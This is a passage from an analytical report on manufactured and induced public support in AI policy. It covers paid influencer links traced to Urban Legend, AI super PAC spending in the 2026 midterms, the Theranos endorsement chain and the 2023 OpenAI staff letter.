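Paid influencers can easily vary their wording, but a firm that pays by results has to measure them, which leaves a trail. Philip Dowdell followed one such trail to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026). His reasoning had four steps.

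1. **Collect the links.** When a reader clicks a shortened link in one of these posts, the browser usually passes through an address called mycreator.studio before it reaches the promoted page. The detour is almost instantaneous, and the address contains a code for the influencer and the campaign. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI.
2. **Connect the address to a firm.** In 2022, the magazine WIRED had identified a different address, exc.to, as one that Urban Legend used. Links from exc.to were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021, including those of a creator who had confirmed a contract with the firm. Many of the links also end in a tag that gives "urban_legend" as the source of the traffic, and none names another source alone.
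3. **Sort the posts by destination.** Dowdell treated each promoted page as one campaign. At least two dozen were about AI, and more than 80 influencers took part in them over more than a year.
4. **Find out how the firm pays.** Archived code from its web app, dated December 2023, includes an agreement under which creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to Urban Legend.

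The links and redirects are documented, and the connection to Urban Legend is about as well established as it can be without the firm's records. The firm declined to comment. Payment for any particular post is a reasonable inference, but the agreement is three years old, and under a pay-per-click arrangement an influencer whose followers ignored the link would have earned little or nothing.

Most of the clients are unknown. One post described itself as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a non-profit connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Most of the other posts disclosed nothing. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and others defended chip sales to China. A group linked to OpenAI's president is unlikely to have paid for attacks on OpenAI, so there were probably several clients with different aims. Some of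 the promoted articles also appear to have been paid for. Four of the five from the site Trending Politics were labelled "Sponsored" there, but a reader of the influencer's post would not have seen the label before clicking.

There is much more direct evidence about Build American AI's other work than similar phrasing. In May 2026, WIRED's Taylor Lorenz reported that the group was courting lifestyle influencers with "left-of-center" audiences through marketing firms. The offer was $5,000 for a TikTok video and came with sample scripts, according to the summary in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the organisers encouraged influencers to talk about the risks China's progress poses to American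 jobs and data privacy. If influencers took the money and didn't say so, their posts are fabricated support, even if some of them do worry about China.

The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, exaggerates somewhat in its headline. The headline lists OpenAI and Palantir as funders, but *The Influence Machine* names OpenAI's president and a co-founder of Palantir, who may have been spending their own money.

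### Payments on the other side

Groups that want stricter AI rules also pay for publicity. ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Public First Action, another such group, announced a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

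Public First Action and ControlAI should be judged by the same standard as Build American AI, which is whether the audience could see who was paying. Public First Action announced its campaign under its own name, which is open persuasion. ControlAI's founder discussed his strategy with a newspaper, so it is hardly a secret, but viewers still need to be told who is paying.

The best evidence of undisclosed payment on the pro-safety side comes from Dowdell's links, since three of the articles that the Urban Legend influencers promoted took a cautious or pro-safety line on AI. Dowdell searched for a tracking address rather than an opinion, so his method would catch a campaign for either side, whereas Johnston started from attacks on a bill and could only have found more of them. The influencers promoted many more pro-industry articles, but the difference is not a fair measure of the two sides'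 conduct, because Urban Legend is one firm and its influencers are mostly right-wing. A firm that works with left-wing creators might have a different mix.

Opponents of a technology are also accused of being secretly paid. Some technology investors say that China is paying for local opposition to data centres, a theory that has spread despite a lack of proof, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

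Secret payment is common well beyond AI. No federal rule requires influencers to disclose payments for political support, and only a few states do (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The regulator in California, one of the states that have investigated, looked into posts in which influencers had not disclosed payments from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor, but closed the case without fines, according to *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026).

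### Recruiting people who already agree

Much of the business of organising public support involves no forgery or secret payments to supporters. *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), by the sociologist Edward Walker, draws on interviews, surveys and public records to study the consultants who organise citizens for paying clients. Corporations are their largest source of business, though some advocacy groups also hire them. In a newspaper article, *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (2012), Walker estimated that the industry was worth $1 billion a year.

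He wrote that businesses often need to "manufacture their own Baptists". This refers to an old story about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws made them money. A company that would profit from a policy likewise looks for people who support it on principle. The word "manufacture" is a little unfair, though, because consultants often find people who already held that view.

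Walker's opening chapter introduces one such person, a student named Connor who had moved between traditional colleges without getting a degree. She then found a for-profit college in her hometown where she could train as a veterinary technician at night and keep her day job. She was happy with the course, though it cost more than $44,000 and critics of for-profit colleges might think it a bad bargain. If a consultant working for the industry paid her bus fare to a hearing, her opinion would still be her own, and she might know things about night classes that the legislators did not.

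Officials are misled when they treat recruited supporters as a representative sample of the public. Suppose the taxi company's consultant telephones 1,000 residents, of whom 300 favour driverless taxis and 700 do not. He helps the 300 write to the council and only thanks the 700. The council receives 300 sincere letters in favour and none against, in a city where most people are opposed. Nobody has fabricated or induced any support, but the letters as a whole are misleading. Americans for Technology Leadership did much the same in 2001. Nancy Brown, a Minnesotan who had hoped the caller would help with her computer, said she disagreed about Microsoft, and nobody sent her a letter expressing that view.

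Disclosure solves most of this problem. If the council knows how the consultant found the 300, it can learn from their reasons and commission a poll to find out how many people share them. Evidence of a common organiser should therefore count against a campaign that claimed to be spontaneous, but hardly at all against one openly organised by a union or company.

### Did anyone change their mind?

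Investigators can show that someone manufactured support, and sometimes who paid for it, but they rarely show that it persuaded anybody. Urban Legend presumably knows how many people clicked on its influencers' links. But a click is evidence only that a person received a message, not that they accepted it, which is Zaller's other step. Nor can we learn from the 18 million comments what Americans thought of net neutrality before or after the comments were submitted.

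The evidence on whether these campaigns sway officials is patchy, but most of it suggests they do not. The attorneys general who received the Microsoft letters said the letters would not sway them, and some were furious. In February 2026, five conservative influencers posted seven similar attacks on a Florida bill to regulate data centres, the last on the night before a committee vote. The committee passed the bill by 24 votes to 1 (Johnston, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*). The FCC did repeal net neutrality, but its chairman already wanted to, so the comments may only have made the decision easier to defend.

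Walker concluded that deceptive astroturfing is often ineffective. In a 2014 article about Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, Walker explained that secretive campaigns often backfire because journalists and advocacy groups expose them. Commentators often assume that such campaigns work. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* calls them "generally quite effective" without measuring their effects.

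He may be right, but we know only about the campaigns that somebody caught, usually because of a repeated sentence, a dead man's name or a typo. If a campaign swayed a committee and left no trace, we wouldn't know about it. To find out whether paid posts change opinions, researchers would need to survey the influencers' followers before and after a campaign and compare them with similar people who never saw it. Dowdell's list of accounts and links would be a good starting point, but he compiled it after most of the campaigns had ended, too late to ask followers what they thought beforehand.

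## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Election results show whether a well-funded campaign won, while the results of most paid posts are unknown. In 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on the midterms, the elections for Congress halfway through a president's term. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. This spending was a large but uncontrolled test of whether money can produce support. The groups chose whom to back, so their candidates differed from other candidates before the spending began.

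### Two camps, both with AI money

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, traced $125 million of the super PAC's funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Leading the Future passes money to two affiliates: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

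The Public First network, launched a few months later to oppose it, wants stricter rules for the most advanced systems. It also has an affiliate for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its non-profit, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic and gave the network's super PACs about $24 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated its money could not go to elections. This restriction may make little practical difference if the non-profit has other donors, since Anthropic's gift frees their money for campaigning. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has other donors, because the law does not require such a group to name them.

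Several smaller groups also favour stricter rules. One is Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors.

Each camp says the other serves private interests. Leading the Future's side argues that regulation protects established companies, which would include Anthropic. That side's own donors would profit from lighter rules.

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million supporting and opposing candidates by 6 November, according to federal filings summarised in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, and groups favouring lighter rules spent $27.9 million. Reports on the campaign's last weeks were not due until December, and another tracker put the total at $79 million. AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to political groups by September, according to Campaign Legal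 Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). This figure is higher partly because the groups had not spent all the money, and partly because spending on candidates excludes other work, such as paying influencers.

### Advertisements about something else

Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the advertisements commonly did not mention AI. Money from Leading the Future paid for an advertisement in Utah that said voters could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. It also paid for one in Texas that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also used opposite messages about Trump, supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

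Another advertisement, quoted in a report carried by ArcaMax, praised an Oregon congresswoman for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs. Some advertisements did discuss AI. A conservative group allied with Leading the Future ran one in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

It makes sense for a campaign to talk about what voters care about. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) found that the cost of living and taxes were the leading issues in federal election advertising that October. But an advertisement about drug companies can't persuade anyone that AI needs more or less regulation. At most it changes who wins, and the winner may then remember who helped.

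Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, gave a similar explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), saying that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Those who push for regulation without the industry's input learn that Leading the Future may target them, and those who champion regulation learn that Public First may help them. On this account, the signal is meant for a few hundred officeholders, and voters matter because they can vote them out.

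A voter who backs McAdams because he opposed MAGA sincerely holds that opinion, but her support may still be manufactured. The advertisement names its sponsor, but most people would not connect the name "Think Big" with AI. Her support is induced only if knowing who was behind the advertisement would have changed her mind, and nobody has measured how many voters that describes. Misuse of her vote would be much easier to show. If McAdams or his backers later cited his victory as evidence that Utah wants light regulation of AI, they would be attributing to her an opinion that the campaign never asked her about.

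It can also be hard to find out who made the advertisements. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the corporations were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

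### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which each party's voters choose its candidates. The networks usually supported incumbents, who nearly always win. The main exception was New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where, by Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law regulating advanced AI. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and said he had enabled deportations, even though a Palantir co-founder was among Leading the Future's donors. Public First and its allies spent between $15 million and $19 million supporting him, depending on which groups count as allies.

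Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two networks he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The race is weak evidence that money decides elections, since the side that spent about twice as much lost. It is also weak evidence that Leading the Future's attacks worked, since Rogelberg notes that observers already expected Lasher to win and that he had $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. If Leading the Future wanted Bores out of Congress, it got that result, but the district chose Lasher, who promised similar rules.

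### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The table shows some of the races in which AI groups spent money at some stage.

| Contest | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million to $4.8 million (counts differ) for Darline Graham, Republican | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican | Democrat |
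| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Republican |

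A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the sponsor does. Public First is the most useful case because it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. All four of its Democrats listed by Gage won, while four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat won with Leading the Future's support.

Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, had the best record on paper, since all ten candidates they targeted lost (11 if you count twice the senator who was on both lists). Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the Democratic wave.

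In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. If so, Public First's allies cannot fairly cite the Democratic victories as evidence of public support for AI safety, just as Leading the Future could not have fairly cited Republican victories as evidence of support for light regulation.

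### Why win rates mislead

Groups of this kind often publish the share of their candidates who won, but a high share doesn't show that their money had an effect. Suppose a super PAC backs 80 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 20 who each have an even chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect 76 + 10 = 86 wins out of 100.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, did something very similar. Its funders include Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, and the AI networks copied its division into Republican and Democratic arms, as The Intercept (2026) describes. After the 2026 elections, Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive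 ones, and about half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates.

Backing a sure winner may earn the group a grateful legislator, and it raises the group's win rate, which impresses other legislators. Leading the Future seems to have followed the same strategy in the autumn. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

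A fairer score would subtract the wins that forecasters expected from the actual wins. But a national wave would distort that score too, because it makes forecasts wrong in the same direction in many races. Losses can also mislead, since a campaign that moved its candidate from 44 to 45 percent changed some votes but still counts as a defeat. The 2026 results rule out that AI money could reliably choose winners, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none. Experiments on late campaign contact suggest that any effect would be small.

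### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

Fairshake's reputation rests largely on one race in 2024. Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who wanted stricter rules for cryptocurrency, mostly on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". It later cited its 2024 win rate as proof that "the voters last year were clear", although most of its advertising had not mentioned cryptocurrency.

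Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him, the most it has ever spent on one race.

The obvious difference between the two years is the national mood. In 2024, Brown did far better than his party's presidential candidate, losing Ohio by less than 4 points while Trump carried it by 11, despite $40 million in spending against Brown. The money could still have decided the race, since fewer than 2 voters in 100 would have had to switch sides to change the result, but Fairshake had no good evidence that it did.

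Congress still passed a law the crypto industry wanted in 2025. It covered stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar, and 18 Democratic senators voted for it. Some may have feared losing their seats as Brown had, while others may simply have liked the bill. Fairshake's influence depended on legislators believing it had defeated Brown, whether or not it had.

### When companies asked voters directly

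Proposition 22, a 2020 California ballot measure, is a better test of whether a technology company can win public support for a policy. A state law could have forced Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and similar companies to treat their drivers as employees. The measure exempted them and gave drivers some narrower benefits instead. The companies spent about $200 million supporting it, roughly ten times as much as their opponents spent, and won with almost 59 percent of the vote.

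Polls by the University of California, Berkeley suggest that the campaign may have mattered. In September, 39 percent of likely voters were in favour, 36 percent were against and 25 percent were undecided. The final vote in favour was about 20 points higher than in that poll, while the vote against was only about 5 points higher. Undecided voters therefore seem to have sided heavily with the companies, as one would expect if advertising works best on people without an opinion. But there was no control group, and many of these voters used the apps and may have worried about higher fares or longer waits.

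Anyone who read the ballot saw the main objection to the measure, because the title stated plainly that it exempted the companies from providing employee benefits to certain drivers. The companies had gone to court to change that wording and failed.

In a survey of early voters that critics often cite, about 40 percent of those who voted yes said they wanted to help drivers earn a living wage. These voters did not necessarily misunderstand the measure. It guaranteed drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, though only for time spent on a job, not waiting for one. Two researchers at Berkeley estimated that the guarantee came to $5.64 an hour after waiting time and expenses. The companies disputed this, and they had the best data on what drivers earned.

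If the campaign led people to expect a living wage that the measure did not guarantee, some of the support was probably induced. Nobody seems to have explained the waiting-time rule to those voters and asked them again, so there is no good estimate of how many would have changed their minds. The measure passed by 17 points, so about 15 percent of yes voters would have had to switch to no to reverse the result. That is well under half the number who mentioned a living wage, so it is possible that enough of them would have switched.

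The AI networks did not put a question like this to voters in 2026. The nearest equivalent was 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry's side lost 40 of them.

### Did the money backfire, or did it work out of sight?

Many commentators concluded that the spending had made AI an issue that hurt the industry. There is decent evidence that other campaigns used the money to attack their opponents. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements promising to hold technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor. Tech Oversight had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the new advertisements attacked Buckhout for accepting an AI super PAC's support, and Guardrails Alliance openly aims to make AI money "politically toxic". As further evidence, Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct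 spending had gone to contested general-election races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Still, Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and most of the advertisements it describes were about data centres, living costs or corruption in Washington rather than super PACs. It points out that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. This is some evidence that the message worked, but it shows only that consultants expected it to move votes, not that it did. Data centres and fears about jobs would probably have made AI unpopular even without Leading the Future. The super PACs gave candidates an easy target, but they probably created little of the hostility.

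How important AI appears to voters depends on how pollsters ask. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Earlier in the year, AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research, though its importance had risen faster than that of any other issue. Some of the gap may reflect a real change over the summer, but it is also easier to call an issue a major factor when you don't have to rank it against others, such as food prices.

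The rival claim is that the money influenced legislators, whatever voters thought. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million, enough for about 12 campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores, but all 535 members of Congress could wonder whether they would be among the 12 targets. A successful threat would also leave little evidence, because legislators would respond by not introducing a bill or not giving a speech. U.S. Steel's influence over Gary had worked in much the same way.

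The direct evidence is thin. *The Influence Machine* cites an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, according to which Leading the Future meant to "make an example" of Bores, and contacts in Washington said that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. This account is third-hand and comes from people who favour those positions. A researcher could get better evidence by checking whether members in close races became quieter about AI after the attacks on Bores began, compared with retiring members.

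Both claims could be true at different times. Legislators may well have been nervous in the spring, when nobody knew how much the money could sway elections, and less so after it failed in South Carolina. Hashim expects Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs and more likely to pass strict rules for frontier AI. If Congress does pass them, that will suggest fear had been holding some members back, although a large Democratic majority might have passed the same rules anyway. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

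## How staff, experts, charities and the press come to back a company

Legislators voting on AI rules usually can't test an AI system, and neither can voters. But they can all see who supports the company that makes it. If the company's engineers stand by it, a children's charity endorses a bill it wants passed and a respected magazine praises its product, it is reasonable to assume that somebody has checked its claims. This support is therefore most useful to a company where facts are hardest to get. It can also be easier to win than public opinion, because the company needs to convince only a few people, and each may assume that one of the others did the checking.

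### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the American company Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its device could run any standard blood test on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. But the device never ran more than 12 kinds of test for patients, and Theranos did most of its testing on other manufacturers' machines. Juries convicted Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). The trials made enough emails and testimony public to trace how one endorsement led to another.

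The chain of support for Theranos began with false documents. In April 2010, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, sent the pharmacy company Walgreens three reports with drug companies' logos on them, including those of Pfizer and Schering-Plough, and described them as the companies' own independent assessments. Theranos had written the reports, and Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the logos herself. Before she sent them, Pfizer had found a Theranos report "not believable" and Schering-Plough had found Holmes "cagey", according to the prosecution's *Answering Brief* (2023).

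Later backers relied on those reports, on Holmes's word, or on one another. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette describes the last two links in this table, which brought in $350 million.

| Backer | What the backer relied on | Who saw or used the endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Walgreens | The three reports, and later a demonstration in which Theranos secretly tested executives' blood on another firm's machine | Investors, whom Holmes told that the partnership was growing |
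| *Wall Street Journal*, 2013 | Claims in an article that Holmes reviewed and approved | Existing investors, to whom she sent the article |
| *Fortune*, 2014 | Holmes's false statement that Theranos bought no analysers from others | New investors, to whom she sent the article |
| Daniel Mosley, lawyer to the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger | The supposed Pfizer report, news stories and the company's own material | Kissinger, a Theranos director, who had asked him to vet the company |
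| Kissinger and Mosley | Mosley's memo | The Walton, Cox and DeVos families |

Suppose, for illustration, that people are three times as likely to endorse a device if it works as if it doesn't. Five independent endorsements would then multiply the odds that it works by 3⁵, or 243. If all five rely on the same report, they multiply the odds by only 3, and if the company doctored that report, they provide almost no evidence that the device works. Someone who sees only a list of famous endorsers can't tell which of these is true.

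Some of the backers did research the company. Mosley read everything he could find and put almost $6 million of his own money into Theranos. The investment firm PFM sent Holmes two pages of questions about what the device could not do, and was told that it had no limitations. But they were relying on the company for information about itself. A phone call to Pfizer could have exposed the report, but the Pfizer logo on it presumably made the call seem unnecessary.

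Holmes's backers also knew different parts of the truth. Walgreens knew that at least 40 percent of patients were having blood drawn from a vein, although Theranos had promised less than 10 percent. James Mattis, a retired general on the board, knew that the military had never used the device to treat soldiers on the battlefield, but Holmes told investors that it had. Mattis believed in the company. He invested $85,000 and had offered to serve without his $150,000 annual fee, according to CBS News. When the *Wall Street Journal* began to expose Theranos in 2015, he first blamed "an aggressive reporter", the George Herald (2021) reported.

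Theranos is one of the few cases with good evidence of what backers would have done if they had known the truth. Investors testified that it would have affected their decisions, although they had a motive to say so because they had lost money. Walgreens's behaviour is better evidence. It cut its target for 2015 from 500 stores to 200 because Theranos was drawing blood from veins. In 2016 it ended the partnership a day after Theranos confirmed that it had voided 31,000 of Walgreens customers' results, which Walgreens said it had first learned from the press (Fortune (2016)). The backers' support was therefore induced. The people who knew most had already begun to leave: several scientists resigned before the 2013 launch, and the laboratory's director followed in 2014.

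### The OpenAI staff letter

The Theranos scientists' resignations suggest that staff are better judges of a company than its directors or investors. The best-known display of staff support in AI came after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board said it dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no examples.

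By Monday, most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at first and more than 700, out of about 770 employees, by the afternoon. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported 737 by evening. Altman was back as chief executive late on Tuesday.

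Altman's supporters can say that the best-informed people in the world endorsed him almost unanimously. The employees who signed the letter had worked under him and knew the products, but they had good reasons to distrust the board. The board had named two interim chief executives in three days, and according to the letter it had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". An employee could reasonably want that board gone regardless of her opinion of Altman.

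But the signatories had not seen the board's evidence. They complained in the letter, which DailyAI reproduced, that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. The staff knew OpenAI well but had little information about the accusation, which concerned what Altman had told four directors in private. This time Altman's opponents held back the facts, and they might have kept some of the staff on their side by giving even two or three examples.

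The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI employees were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the firing put the sale in jeopardy (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, perhaps more, and the sale was back on track once Altman returned (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each, though the real amounts must have varied greatly and outside investors could sell too. Threatening to leave was also fairly safe because, according to the letter, Microsoft had promised everyone a job.

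Staff also faced pressure from colleagues. Early signatures are better evidence of real support than late ones, because anyone who still hadn't signed after 700 others had was refusing conspicuously, and Altman might soon be their boss again. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been on the board that dismissed Altman. Staff put increasing pressure on him over the weekend to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam* (2023), and he then signed the letter.

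In May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Former employee Jacob Hilton said he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", while Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity to stay free to speak (Fortune, 2024). Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. But leaked documents suggested that he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. OpenAI then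 dropped the clause and began releasing former staff from it.

These agreements probably don't explain the letter, because they bound people who had left, and many of the signatories may not have known about them. But they made it harder for current staff to learn why colleagues had gone, and they made former employees' silence useless as evidence that they had no complaints.

### What witnesses said in 2026

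More of the board's evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman to give to directors, RTÉ reported. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Helen Toner, a former director, said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

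Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said the board had heard reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). This is hearsay, but if it is true, some staff heard Altman's version first, directly from him.

Altman denied the central charge, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of misunderstandings (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)). Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers had a strong reason to make Altman look dishonest. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been candid with his board.

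Sutskever's testimony is the most useful for interpreting the letter. Few people can have had more evidence against Altman, yet he signed, so a signatory may have wanted the company to survive without thinking Altman was honest. Murati, too, publicly sided with the staff that Monday, although she later testified that Altman had at times been deceptive with her. People who sign a petition also can't state their reservations in it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that after Altman's return she had worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Nobody could have learned from the letter how many signatories shared that worry.

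The letter was not fabricated support, and nobody has shown that it was induced. It is good evidence that the staff preferred Altman to the board that fired him, but very weak evidence about whether he had misled that board. To find out whether the signatories think he did, someone would have to ask them again, anonymously, now that they can read the testimony. Those who still hold shares would have even more at stake than in 2023, because the company's valuation has risen about tenfold, to $852 billion.

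### Money for experts and charities

Many outside experts depend on the company's money, even though they own no shares in it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

The best evidence on whether company funding changes research findings comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies funded by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their methods were no worse by the usual measures, so the bias probably comes from choices made before and after the study is run, such as which rival treatment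 to test against and which results to publish.

Funding also affects which questions researchers ask. In a 2018 review of studies on this effect, Fabbri and colleagues found that companies tend to steer research towards products they can sell. AI research has no comparable body of evidence, but the effect could well be larger there. A professor who wants to make models faster may get free computing power from an AI company, while one who wants to study the company's unpublished safety tests needs its permission. The literature as a whole could therefore give too favourable a picture of the company even if every paper in it is correct.

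The best study of how charities come to back a company is *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), in which the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared corporate donations with the comments that companies and charities sent to US regulators. Soon after receiving a donation, a charity was more likely to comment on the same proposed rule as its donor, and its comments were more like the donor's. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the regulator's explanation of the final rule tended to resemble the company's comments more closely. Regulators may have mistaken the charities' comments for independent support. Companies no doubt give to charities that already agree with them, but that alone would not explain why the comments came soon after the donations.

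In a recent AI case, charities joined a campaign without knowing whose it was. In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's charity Common Sense Media openly merged their rival Californian ballot proposals into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) named OpenAI in its headline. A new group funded only by OpenAI, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, then asked child-safety organisations to support the effort.

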